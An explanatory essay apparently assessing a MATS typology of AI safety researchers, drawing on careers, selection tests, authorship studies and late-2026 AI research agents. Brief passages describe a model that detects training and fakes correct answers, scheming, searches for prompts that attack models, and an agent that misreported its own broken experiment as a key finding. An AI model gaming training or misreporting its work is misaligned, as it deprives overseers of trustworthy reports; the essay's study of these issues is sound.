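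In 2020, Olah, Nick Cammarata and others published research that treated individual neurons as the building blocks of vision models. Researchers were still debating how readable neurons are in 2026. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, argued in an October 2026 essay that most neurons in a language model do one main job, based on a preliminary audit. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had rated only about 2% of neurons as readable. Nanda replied that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose.

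Olah and his colleagues made something close to a connector's contribution. They proposed a way of thinking about networks in general, which helped other researchers know what to look for. People argued about it for six years, which rarely happens with a single experiment.

In 2020 Olah was at least as much a connector as an iterator. MATS could correctly object that his group made its discoveries by looking closely at networks and didn't start from a theory of how AI becomes dangerous. But the group's belief that a network's weights contain readable algorithms was also a theory, and it guided their choice of experiments long before anyone could show that it held for large models.

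Calling Olah an iterator also hides how he differs from Nanda, who worked in Olah's team at Anthropic and helped to extend the approach to language models. The grokking paper relies heavily on that work. In it, Nanda thanks Olah for his mentorship and says the investigation would never have happened without it. Nanda was then advancing a line of research that Olah had opened, and the types exist to distinguish those two roles.

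Olah's work has since moved even further from the experiments. He co-founded Anthropic, and Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reported in April that all seven co-founders were still there. The Catholic Herald's *The machine in the garden* describes him meeting religious leaders to discuss how to make Claude morally good and whether AI models might be conscious. These meetings could count as connecting under Kidd's looser description of connectors as people who carry ideas between disciplines.

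Other people now set the agenda. Lindsey (2026) announced in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards work likely to help safety within 18 months.

Christiano's early record is surprisingly similar to Olah's, although MATS put him on the other list. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method relies on the fact that people can often tell which of two answers is better even if they can't write down a rule for good answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which Christiano co-wrote, applied it to summaries of Reddit posts.

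The researchers first showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better. They then trained a reward model to score summaries so that the scores predicted these choices. The difference between two scores, *d*, is the predicted log odds that people prefer the first summary, so the probability is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Finally, they trained the summarising model to earn high scores. They could then collect comparisons of its new summaries and repeat the process.

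Christiano fits the connector type in this paper, since he and his colleagues turned a general idea about human judgement into something they could test. But the project was also thoroughly experimental, with the kind of feedback loop typical of iterators' work. Someone who knew Christiano only from this paper could easily have classed him as an iterator, like Nanda.

Christiano's later jobs are harder to match with any type. After OpenAI he founded the Alignment Research Center, and from 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says Christiano's main job is again leading the center. It is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely, so this work falls largely outside the MATS types.

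In September 2026 Christiano also joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and that he hoped to help oversee how OpenAI manages that risk. Like an amplifier's job, this oversight takes technical judgement and works through other people. It differs in that a safety committee may sometimes have to stop researchers rather than help them get more done.

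### Researchers who cross boundaries

Hendrycks is listed as an iterator, but Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Hendrycks "maybe crosses some boundaries". Kidd didn't explain the remark, but Hendrycks's career suggests a possible meaning. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Hendrycks led the work on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that AI companies used for years to compare language models. Writing and running such an exam is experimental work, which fits an iterator, but a popular benchmark also influences what thousands of other researchers try to improve.

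Hendrycks later co-founded the Center for AI Safety with Oliver Zhang, who had also co-founded MATS and became the center's chief operating officer. Zhang's job resembles an amplifier's, so the two could divide the work. Hendrycks does some amplifying too. The Center for AI Safety's *Archive* credits Hendrycks as a co-author of all twelve issues of its newsletter from mid-June to late November 2026. The issues explain elections, lawsuits and new AI models without assuming a technical background. "Iterator" describes Hendrycks fairly well as a student in 2020, but it leaves out much of what Hendrycks does as a founder.

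Turner and Hubinger are both connectors on the MATS list, but their best-known theories conflict. In his early work, Hubinger warned that training might produce a model with a single goal, different from the one its developers intended. Such a model could detect that it was in training and give the right answers only to get through it. Turner's shard theory instead describes a model as a collection of habits that different situations trigger.

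The theories suggest different experiments, as a connector's theories should. If a model has one hidden goal, knowing that goal should help researchers make sense of its behaviour in very different situations. If it has many separate habits, researchers should be able to change one without changing most of the others.

Kidd told Haimes that some people are great at both a connector's and an iterator's work, and gave Turner as the example. Besides shard theory, Kidd mentioned gradient routing, a method Turner helped develop that trains chosen parts of a network on chosen data. Developing it required making it work on real networks. But Kidd called both projects "very theoretically informed", so they are better evidence that Turner is a connector who can do experiments than that Turner belongs equally to both types.

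Hubinger now has a large experimental programme to think about. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* lists him as Alignment Science Lead at Anthropic, which has been expanding its alignment science team quickly. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research on keeping AI systems safe even if they can't be trusted, also depends on people unlike himself. Kidd once asked him how to train more people like him, and Shlegeris suggested reading about game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. Yet the people he mentors at MATS mostly train as iterators.

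### Amplifiers who began as researchers

Kidd counts the physics doctorate as an iterator's work, but was organising people before and during it. Kidd told Haimes about leadership roles in the Scouts and three or four years of running a university effective altruism group. As a participant in the MATS pilot, Kidd did a two-month research project and gave the organisers recommendations on running the programme. They invited Kidd to help with the next round. Kidd wanted more contact with people than research had involved.

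Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that other people founded MATS and that Kidd's own contribution was to scale it and drive its strategy from mid-2022. MATS has roughly doubled in size every year. Its mentors and fellows choose the research questions, and the fellows run the experiments.

Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, followed a similar path. In a recruitment post for MATS, Filan describes doing a doctorate in AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and then deciding against a research career. Filan had most enjoyed being around researchers and talking about their work, and looked for a job doing that. Research managers help fellows stay productive, communicate with their mentors and plan what to do next. Filan has also helped select mentors, and fellows on one project made Filan a co-author of their paper.

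On average, MATS fellows estimate that research management lets them get 18% more done. By that estimate, a manager who supports six fellows adds 6 × 0.18 = 1.08 fellows' worth of work. Filan thought it plausible but not obvious that the figures could be accepted as stated. Fellows can't observe how they would have done without a manager, and MATS was using the estimate to recruit. One former fellow commented that the benefit had been more than 100%, but people who had gained little from their managers had less reason to comment.

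Nanda gives much the same reason for managing people. He says he can have far more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better. He is an amplifier in the same sense as Filan, but he also helps decide what the researchers investigate.

Two other MATS research managers had done research before taking the job. Jeffrey Heninger had worked on fusion and the history of technology, and Avery Griffin first came to MATS as a researcher. MATS looks for research managers with research experience, so people who had only ever managed would probably not get the job. These examples therefore don't show that amplifying is usually a second career.

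### Person, stage or task?

The table shows how much some of these researchers' work changed.

| Person and time | Who posed the questions? | Who ran the experiments? | Whom did they manage or mentor? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, 2023 | Earlier researchers, with a suggestion from Steinhardt | Mostly Nanda | No team of his own | Iterator |
| Nanda, 2025–26 | Nanda and his team | Mostly colleagues and mentees | The DeepMind team and MATS fellows | Iterator and amplifier |
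| Olah, 2020 | Olah and colleagues | The same group | OpenAI's interpretability team | Connector |
| Olah, early years at Anthropic | Olah and colleagues | Colleagues including Nanda | Nanda, among others | Connector and amplifier |
| Christiano, 2020 | Christiano and colleagues | The OpenAI team | Alignment researchers at OpenAI | Connector |
| Christiano, 2026 | Christiano and colleagues | The work is mainly theoretical | The Alignment Research Center | No clear type |
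| Kidd, during the doctorate | Kidd, within established physics | Kidd | A student group | Iterator |
| Kidd, 2026 | MATS mentors and fellows | MATS fellows | MATS staff | Amplifier |

If the types are lasting traits, people should keep making the same kind of contribution when their jobs change. Christiano returned to theory after two years in government, and Kidd organised people throughout a career in physics. Researchers who did quite different work well whenever their circumstances changed would be evidence against this view. Nanda comes closest, since he took over a team without planning to and thinks it has gone reasonably well.

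A believer in lasting traits could answer that Nanda had always been a good manager and only needed an opening. This may be right, but the same answer could explain any career after the fact. To test the view, its supporters would have to predict, before anyone is promoted, which researchers will manage well.

If the types are stages, careers should follow a similar order, most naturally from running experiments to choosing them and then to leading other people. Nanda and Hendrycks roughly did this, but Hubinger began with theory, and Kidd led people before becoming a researcher. Someone who managed a large team and then happily went back to running experiments alone would also be evidence against stages. Most of these people did gain more responsibility for others as they became senior, but this is weak evidence for stages because promotion usually brings such responsibility.

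If the types describe tasks, one person should do several kinds of work on the same project, and the mixture should change as the project does. On the grokking paper, for example, Steinhardt contributed an idea that organised the research and also edited the text. Olah proposed a new way to study networks, studied them and won over sceptics. The task view would be doubtful if people stuck to one kind of work when their project badly needed another, or were consistently bad at anything else. Growing organisations reported something similar to MATS, saying that people with strong research taste tended to be worse at compromise.

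These careers fit the task view best, but people don't choose their tasks at random. Filan moved towards conversations with researchers and Christiano towards theory, though both had other options. An employer who wants an iterator might therefore ask which experiments an applicant has run and whether they want to run more. Asking what type of person the applicant is would reveal less, and the answer might be out of date within three years.

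### Why famous researchers are a biased sample

The examples make the types look more accurate than they are, because yams and colleagues left out influential people who didn't fit. If only eight of 40 influential researchers fitted, a list of those eight would make the types look perfect, although they failed to describe 80% of the group. Perez may be an even weaker test, since he was bound to fit if yams and colleagues had him in mind when they defined an iterator.

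People whose work came to nothing are missing too. Suppose 100 beginners set out as connectors and 100 as iterators. Five of the connectors start famous agendas and the others leave the field, while 70 of the iterators find steady jobs and five become famous. A list of famous researchers would include five of each, so a beginner could conclude that both paths are equally promising. Kidd's remark that everyone already knows the good connectors worsens this problem, because it nearly makes fame part of the definition.

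Famous researchers also get sole credit for their teams' work. Wiblin calls Christiano one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, says he invented it. Such accounts make the person with the idea look more like a pure connector than they were, and readers overlook the colleagues who ran the experiments. Amplifiers are the easiest to overlook because the results of their work appear under other people's names. This may be why a report that says growing organisations most want amplifiers didn't name one.

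There is also a bias in the other direction, because senior people have had more time to pick up one another's skills, as yams and colleagues acknowledge, and can choose their own mixture of work. Nanda, for example, was easier to classify in 2023 than in 2026. The types could therefore describe ordinary applicants better than they describe the famous researchers used to illustrate them. To find out, someone would have to follow everyone who entered the field in a given year, including those who left, and record what work they did on each project.

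## Can tests, ratings and authorship records tell the types apart?

Nobody has followed a whole year's entrants in this way, or published any other direct test of the three types. MATS has collected some of the data a test would need, including coding scores and mentors' ratings. Studies of science in general have sorted researchers by what they contribute to papers and found distinct roles, but the largest study puts a connector's work and an amplifier's work in the same role.

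### What a test would have to show

The strongest evidence for the types would be that researchers' abilities fall into three clusters, with few people in between. Those abilities would also have to stay fairly stable, because a type that changes every year is a poor guide to a career. Finally, knowing someone's type would have to help an employer predict which jobs that person will do well.

Suppose six people each get separate scores out of ten for theory, experiments and coordination. The table shows the scores they might get, in that order, in three imaginary worlds.

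| Person | Highest score | World of clusters | World of continuous spread | World of one general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Theory | 9, 3, 2 | 8, 4, 3 | 9, 8, 8 |
| B | Theory | 8, 2, 3 | 7, 6, 2 | 8, 7, 7 |
| C | Experiments | 3, 9, 2 | 5, 7, 3 | 6, 7, 6 |
| D | Experiments | 2, 8, 3 | 4, 6, 5 | 5, 6, 5 |
| E | Coordination | 2, 3, 9 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 3, 4 |
| F | Coordination | 3, 2, 8 | 5, 3, 7 | 2, 2, 3 |

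If MATS labelled everyone by their highest score, it would find two connectors, two iterators and two amplifiers in every world. So being able to sort people into three groups doesn't show that there are three kinds of people.

In the case where scores are spread continuously, D counts as an iterator and E as an amplifier, although they differ by only one point on two of the scores. D is more like E than like C, the other iterator. The labels may still be useful, but someone could draw the lines elsewhere with equal justification.

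If there is only one general ability, A coordinates better than either of the supposed amplifiers, but A can hold only one job. E trails A by six points in theory, five in experiments and four in coordination, so E may well end up managing, where the gap is smallest. So people could settle into three kinds of job even if they differed in only one kind of ability.

Correlations would help separate some of these cases. The correlation between theory and experiments is about −0.5 in the first world, −0.2 in the second and 0.95 in the third. A strong positive correlation would count against the types, but a negative one could come from either clusters or a continuous spread, so researchers would also need to look for gaps between groups.

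The most useful evidence would come from watching people in different jobs. If researchers fall into distinct clusters, A should do better than C at designing an agenda and worse at running experiments. If A did better at both, employers would do better to look for the most able applicant than for the right type.

### Papers, code and timed tests

yams and colleagues thought that iterators, at least, were easy to measure. They would compare postdocs by their code contributions as well as their papers, with quality held equal. They made a similar claim about CodeSignal, a company that runs timed programming tests. If two people get the same score, the one who finished sooner is the stronger iterator.

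A commenter called this an over-claim. Two good papers can differ tenfold in the work behind them, and some reasonable projects never lead to a paper. Managers often decide which directions a researcher pursues and when to abandon them. Some academics have built careers on getting their names on as many papers as possible. The commenter had taken many CodeSignal tests and thought they mainly rewarded practice with a small set of patterns. Senior engineers need to write code that colleagues can read and maintain, which often means writing it more slowly. Applicants can game all these measures.

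The commenter accepted that they give an employer some information when there are many applicants. MATS basically agreed and replied that it didn't want to rely too heavily on coding tests or publication counts when choosing participants.

A count of papers may also penalise the habits that make a good iterator. Suppose two postdocs each start six projects in three years. One has a supervisor who picks safe topics, and all six become papers. The other picks riskier questions, drops four of them within weeks when quick experiments go badly, and finishes the remaining two. The second postdoc may have shown better research taste, but has a third as many papers. The condition about equal quality doesn't solve this, since it applies only to papers that exist. An employer would have to ask about the abandoned projects, and would then have little need for the count.

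These measures also don't separate iterators from anyone else. They rank people on a single scale, and most connectors can run experiments too, so someone with a perfect coding score could be either a connector or an iterator.

MATS used CodeSignal to screen some applicants for its winter 2023–24 programme. It could afford tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so the mentors had to choose who took one. Only 15% of applicants got the maximum of 600 points, compared with 40% of those who were eventually admitted. Mentors evidently favoured high scorers or qualities that high scorers tend to have, but this doesn't show that high scorers did better research. The score was also of little use for comparing the people admitted, because so many had full marks.

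Some mentors cared about other things. One mentor rejected two applicants, one with a perfect score and one with a nearly perfect score, then told MATS in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

MATS has since broadened its tests. All applicants now take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, and MATS tells those who reach the empirical work test to expect three to five hours of coding. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a coding test and a research taste test that took only about an hour and a half each. The applicant found neither test especially easy to prepare for, which partly answers the worry about gaming. But MATS advises people applying to work with mentors who screen for code to practise coding challenges, so some high scores probably reflect practice.

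A test of taste comes closer than a test of speed to measuring what MATS wants to know. It is useful only if people who score well go on to choose better projects, and finding that out takes years. MATS would need to compare each person's score with their later work. Ideally it would also follow some of the people it turned down, since otherwise it can't know whether low scorers would have done just as well.

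Few programmes publish anything close to this. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* criticises BlueDot Impact for advertising that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months without defining such roles, giving the number of graduates or explaining its method. The essay also notes that MATS and ARENA, another training programme, publish reports with more modest figures. But even an accurate placement rate describes a whole cohort, so it can't show whether a particular test picked the right people.

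Nanda's selection process is closer to an iterator's real work. For the same winter programme, he asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability and show their progress. He took 30 people into a remote training phase and chose ten of them based mainly on a research sprint they did in pairs. In a sprint, people have to pick a question, test it and decide what to do next, so taste and speed both matter. But a weak researcher may have a strong partner, and the process takes a lot of time. A hundred applicants would spend about 1,000 hours on the first task alone, mostly on applications that fail.

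### Weeks of conversation

According to most interviewees, recognising a connector takes even longer, because several experts have to talk with the person over a period of weeks. If three experts each spent an hour a week with a candidate for four weeks, the assessment would take 12 hours. Assessing all 429 people who applied to MATS in the winter of 2023–24 this way would have taken 5,148 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work for one person. In practice, experts can do this only for people they have already noticed.

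The method does suit what it tries to measure, because connectors mature in large part by revising their theories under criticism. Experts can point out a flaw in a candidate's argument and see the following week whether the candidate has repaired the argument, abandoned it or ignored the flaw, which no 90-minute test allows.

Experts may prefer people who share their theories. MATS could check this by having two groups of experts talk to the same candidates separately, then comparing their choices. Expert approval can also help bring about the success it predicts. If a well-known researcher calls someone promising, that person gets introductions, funding and better colleagues. With those advantages, even people chosen at random might outperform those who were passed over.

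The few interviewees who thought a programming test or a general intelligence test would be enough in effect assumed, as in the last column of the table, that one ability lies behind all three types. If so, any good test of that ability will find future connectors, iterators and amplifiers. The majority who insisted on conversation presumably thought connectors had something that such tests miss, but neither group offered data.

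### What mentors' ratings can show

Halfway through the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors to rate their participants out of ten on four qualities, and they rated 56 of the 63. The averages were 7.4 for depth (technical skill in the chosen area of research), 6.9 for breadth (understanding of the major alignment organisations' agendas), 7.2 for research taste and 7.0 for "theory of change" (the participant's account of how their work could reduce the risks from AI).

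Average ratings can't show whether researchers fall into types. In the invented table, the three abilities have equal averages both in the world of clusters (4.5 each) and in the world of one general ability (5.5 each). Testing for the types requires knowing whether participants with high marks for depth tended to have high or low marks for breadth, but MATS published no correlations between the ratings.

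Such correlations would be hard to interpret anyway. A mentor who is delighted with one result may give high marks for everything (a halo effect). Mentors also have different standards. One described giving sevens and eights to people they were excited about, and feeling bad about giving a nine or ten unless it was obviously justified. If half the mentors add two points to every mark, the four ratings will be correlated even if the underlying abilities are unrelated.

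The sample is also small. With 56 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 between depth and breadth would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04, which is almost no relationship, to 0.52, which is a fairly close one.

The ratings miss almost all of an amplifier's strengths, because none of them covers managing people or coordinating projects. A participant who kept three colleagues' work on track could still get mediocre marks on all four. Connectors and iterators are easier to identify from the ratings. Breadth and theory of change are closer to a connector's strengths, and depth is closer to an iterator's, so MATS could check whether its participants tended to have one set of strengths or the other.

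Mentors also predicted what the 56 participants could achieve within a year if they wanted to. They thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a research organisation. At least ten people must therefore be in both of the first two groups. This overlap would occur if a single ability mattered for both goals, but also if both goals suited iterators.

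The nine potential founders are more interesting, because starting an organisation takes skills that writing a paper doesn't. MATS could compare their ratings with everyone else's and find out how many of the nine founded anything. If their ratings clearly differed from the others' and their careers then differed too, that would be some evidence for distinct types.

There is little evidence on whether a researcher's type is stable. Participants rated themselves at the start and end of the programme, and their average marks rose by 1.93 points for breadth, 1.53 for depth, 1.35 for taste and 1.25 for theory of change. If their abilities really changed this much in ten weeks, a type assigned at application could soon be wrong. But participants couldn't see their earlier answers, and some gave themselves lower marks at the end, perhaps because they had discovered how much they didn't know. Mentors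 also tended to rate participants' depth and breadth higher than the participants did.

After its later interviews, MATS recommended standardised evaluations. These would make the questions the same for everyone, but they wouldn't correct for some mentors rating more strictly than others. To correct for that, two people would have to rate each participant independently. Research managers could provide the second rating, and they would be better placed than most mentors to notice who helps colleagues get more done.

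### Roles in science at large

Other sciences have far more data. In the early 2000s, journals such as *Nature* and *PNAS* began publishing statements of what each author contributed to a paper. Biomedical journals were among the first, and psychology, physics and chemistry followed. Researchers have since used these statements to study how scientists divide their work.

In *Task specialization across research careers*, Robinson-Garcia, Costas, Sugimoto and colleagues (2020) used 70,694 papers from PLOS journals to train a statistical model to predict authors' contributions, then applied it to 222,925 scientists and about 6.2 million papers. They found three profiles, which they called leader, specialised and supporting. All three appeared among early-career and mid-career scientists, but there was no leader profile among the most junior and no specialised profile among the most senior.

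These profiles are extremes, and the method, archetypal analysis, describes each scientist as a mixture of them, such as 60% leader, 30% specialised and 10% supporting. It can do this whether people form clusters or spread out evenly, so finding three profiles doesn't prove that there are three kinds of scientist. The mixtures are consistent with yams and colleagues' expectation that few real researchers would fit one type purely.

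The changes between career stages suggest that roles depend partly on seniority. They may also depend on who gets which work, since men were more often leaders and women more often specialised, especially in early and mid-career. A record of people's past work therefore doesn't establish what they were capable of.

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, studied 89,575 contribution statements from *PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE*. They took the 25 most common verbs in the statements and used an algorithm to group those that often described the same author.

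| Group | Verbs | Nearest MATS type |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Conceive, design, lead, supervise, coordinate, interpret, write | Connector and amplifier, with some of an iterator's work |
| Direct support | Help, assist, prepare, develop, collect, generate, purify, carry, do, perform, conduct, analyse | Iterator |
| Indirect support | Participate, provide, contribute, comment, discuss, edit | No clear type |

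The lead group combines work that MATS assigns to different people. Connectors conceive and interpret research, while amplifiers mainly supervise and coordinate. In these journals, the same authors tended to do both kinds of work. An iterator's work is split between two groups, because designing an experiment counts as leading and performing it counts as direct support. The groups look more like Shah's division into research leads and contributors than like the MATS types.

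This doesn't refute the typology. The algorithm grouped verbs, so it shows which activities go together, but scientists could still vary continuously. About 68% of the statements came from *PLOS ONE*, which publishes a lot of biomedical research. One of the common verbs was "purify", and none referred specifically to writing software. In a typical biology laboratory, the professor has the ideas, raises the money and supervises everyone, so "conceive" and "supervise" go together. A company that employs people managers alongside research leads could produce a different pattern with people of the same abilities.

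Xu and colleagues then built a model to identify leads on papers without contribution statements. It used authors' career length, citations, number of topics and previous papers. About 79% of the authors it labelled as leads were leads, and it found about 79% of all leads. Because career length and past output were among its inputs, the model was partly detecting seniority. The researchers applied it to about 16.4 million papers published between 1950 and 2015.

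For each paper, they calculated an L ratio, the share of authors who did any leading work. A team of five with two leads has a ratio of 0.4, which is about the average in the contribution statements. The model's estimates correlated at 0.66 with the real values, which means they accounted for around 44% of the variation between teams. The estimates are accurate enough to find broad patterns in millions of papers, but not to judge a particular team.

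Teams with a higher share of leads produced more novel papers, which had more influence in the long run. Teams with a lower share tended to develop existing ideas and got more citations in the short term. Their leads published more, while the supporting authors published less. These patterns held when Xu and colleagues compared the same scientist on different teams and allowed for team size, though they cautioned that the causes remain unclear. For instance, a scientist may choose to work with equals because of an unusual idea, so the idea would explain the team's structure.

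If the structure does matter, an employer could do harm by taking the types too literally. Suppose a project has five iterators, one amplifier and one connector. If only the connector and the amplifier lead, the L ratio is 2/7, or about 0.29. If two of the iterators also help to design the research and write the paper, it rises to 4/7, or about 0.57. Xu and colleagues suggest giving junior scientists leading roles for this reason. A manager who gives the connector all the design work, because connectors design agendas, may end up with a more efficient team but less original research.

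### What a contribution statement leaves out

A reader can learn little about researcher types from a single contribution statement, such as the one printed with Xu and colleagues' own paper. All three authors designed the research, performed it and wrote the paper, while only Xu analysed the data. By their own method, all three are leads and the L ratio is 1. A reader can't tell from the statement who had the original idea, who chose the comparison between flat and hierarchical teams, or who kept the work on schedule, so any of the three could be a connector, an iterator or an amplifier.

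The statement in Nanda's paper on grokking is more informative but still hard to classify. Of its five authors, Nanda and Steinhardt are clearly leads in Xu and colleagues' sense, while Lieberum and Smith mostly did supporting work. Chan helped to make the paper clear. If that counts as writing, Chan is a lead and the ratio is 0.6, but if it counts as editing, Chan's role is supporting and the ratio is 0.4.

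Statements like these could still help identify connectors and iterators if authors recorded who proposed the question, who chose each main experiment, and which theory or earlier result prompted it. Someone could then check whether the same people kept doing the same kind of work across ten or twenty papers.

Amplifiers would remain hard to study because many of them never become authors. The fellows made Filan, their research manager, a co-author. If they had only thanked Filan in the acknowledgements, a study of authors' contributions would have missed the same work.

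## How AI research agents may change demand for each type

Past papers are also a poor guide to which researchers employers will want once AI agents do much of the research. These agents carry out long tasks, such as writing and running an experiment, with little human help. Two forecasts are based on the assumption that agents will take over routine technical work, but they differ on which type of researcher will be in more demand. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that amplifiers would probably become the most sought-after type in the next year or two.

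### Why connectors might gain, and why amplifiers might

Agents could increase demand for connectors by helping iterators work through ideas faster. Suppose a research agenda contains 60 worthwhile experiments and five iterators each finish one a month, so the agenda lasts a year. If agents let each iterator finish four a month, the agenda lasts three months, and the team needs four such agendas a year instead of one. Laboratory leaders who have more ideas than staff would notice a shortage of ideas only after working through their backlog.

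Kidd argued that AI tools lower the technical skill needed to contribute and that agents then take over more of the technical work, so management, networking and other people skills become scarce by comparison. Kidd warned iterators that they would be left behind if they didn't learn to manage, including managing AI systems. But Kidd added that the change could be delayed by slower progress or by "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder.

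Both forecasts could come true, since connectors can become more valuable while employers still want amplifiers most. They conflict mainly over team size. An amplifier who makes ten researchers 20% more productive adds the work of two researchers. If agents make everyone 2.5 times as productive, an organisation could keep only four people and do the same work as before. A 20% improvement would still add the work of two researchers without agents, but hiring a fifth researcher would add the work of 2.5. The amplifier also probably couldn't achieve 20%, because four people have much less to coordinate than ten. If the organisation instead keeps all ten people, or hires ten more because the work needs less technical skill, it needs amplifiers at least as much as before.

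The number of people working on each agenda would therefore help distinguish between the forecasts. It should fall if agents replace iterators and leave connectors scarce, and hold steady or rise if Kidd is right. Seeing where work is delayed inside a laboratory would also help. If chips sit idle because nobody has a good experiment to run, the laboratory needs a connector. If finished results wait for weeks because nobody has got the right people to make a decision, it needs an amplifier. If they wait because nobody can tell whether they are correct, it needs an experienced iterator, though neither forecast predicts greater demand for that type.

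### What agents could do by late 2026

A research project involves choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, judging the result and coordinating the people involved. Agents have made the most progress with code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. Fable 5.2 also scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test for agents, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1.

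Agents can also run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, used AlphaEvolve, a system that prompts language models to keep modifying the best programs found so far. AlphaEvolve searched for probe designs that would still work on unfamiliar inputs, which is where the probe in the earlier hypothetical project failed. It also searched for more effective prompts for attacking a model. People had already decided that these problems were worth solving.

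*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gave agents more of the project. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had to fix one known failing in a model, such as deceiving users, flattering them or obeying prompts meant to get round its safeguards. The agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked its scores on safety tests, and tried again many times. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents also largely preserved the model's general abilities. The paper suggests that such agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

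The comparison favoured the agents, because each person offered an idea once, while the agents could revise theirs after every test. Suppose each attempt by an agent has only a 5% chance of beating the best human idea, and the attempts are independent. After 50 attempts, which take about 25 hours of training, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. The agents may have won by doing an iterator's work quickly and cheaply, rather than by having better ideas. People had also chosen the failings and supplied tests that scored every attempt.

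Designing an experiment is harder for agents when the question is open-ended. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. However, Epoch had dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it had partly automated that job.

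A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. The alignment agents didn't have that weakness, probably because the software around them kept them revising.

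Judging results is a more serious problem. In one of the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A good iterator would have suspected the setup, just as the one with the probe suspected the 93%. Hong also found that models had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work, so adding an AI reviewer may not solve the problem.

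Agents do much better when a reliable score can replace judgement. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects such as animation, architecture and data analysis, human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept an AI's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Opus 4.8, the model behind the alignment agents, succeeded on only 8.3% of projects. Many of these projects need visual skills that alignment research doesn't, so the missing score explains only part of the gap. The best result was rising quickly, from 2.5% when the test came out to 15.8% for Fable 5.

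Some of the most important judgements in AI safety have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a programme in which people and copies of one AI model work out how to align the next, with people delegating more of the research each time. The final product is a calibrated probability that the next model isn't scheming (roughly, pursuing its own goals while pretending to cooperate). The plan works only if the first model in the series isn't scheming either. An agent can't improve this estimate by trial and error, as it can a safety score, because nobody can look up whether a model was scheming.

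There is less evidence that agents can choose good questions. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. Fable 5.2 can generate options and pick one. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how the model, asked to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year, screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. But it would take a year to find out whether that was a good choice. A research agenda can take even longer to evaluate, so the ability to choose good ones is hard to test and train.

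The operating system project shows that a model can coordinate a thousand other agents, but none of these experiments tested whether a model could get a small group of human researchers to agree.

### How much faster research has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the combined effect in a real company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic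 without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it could help other developers go faster. In the same statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

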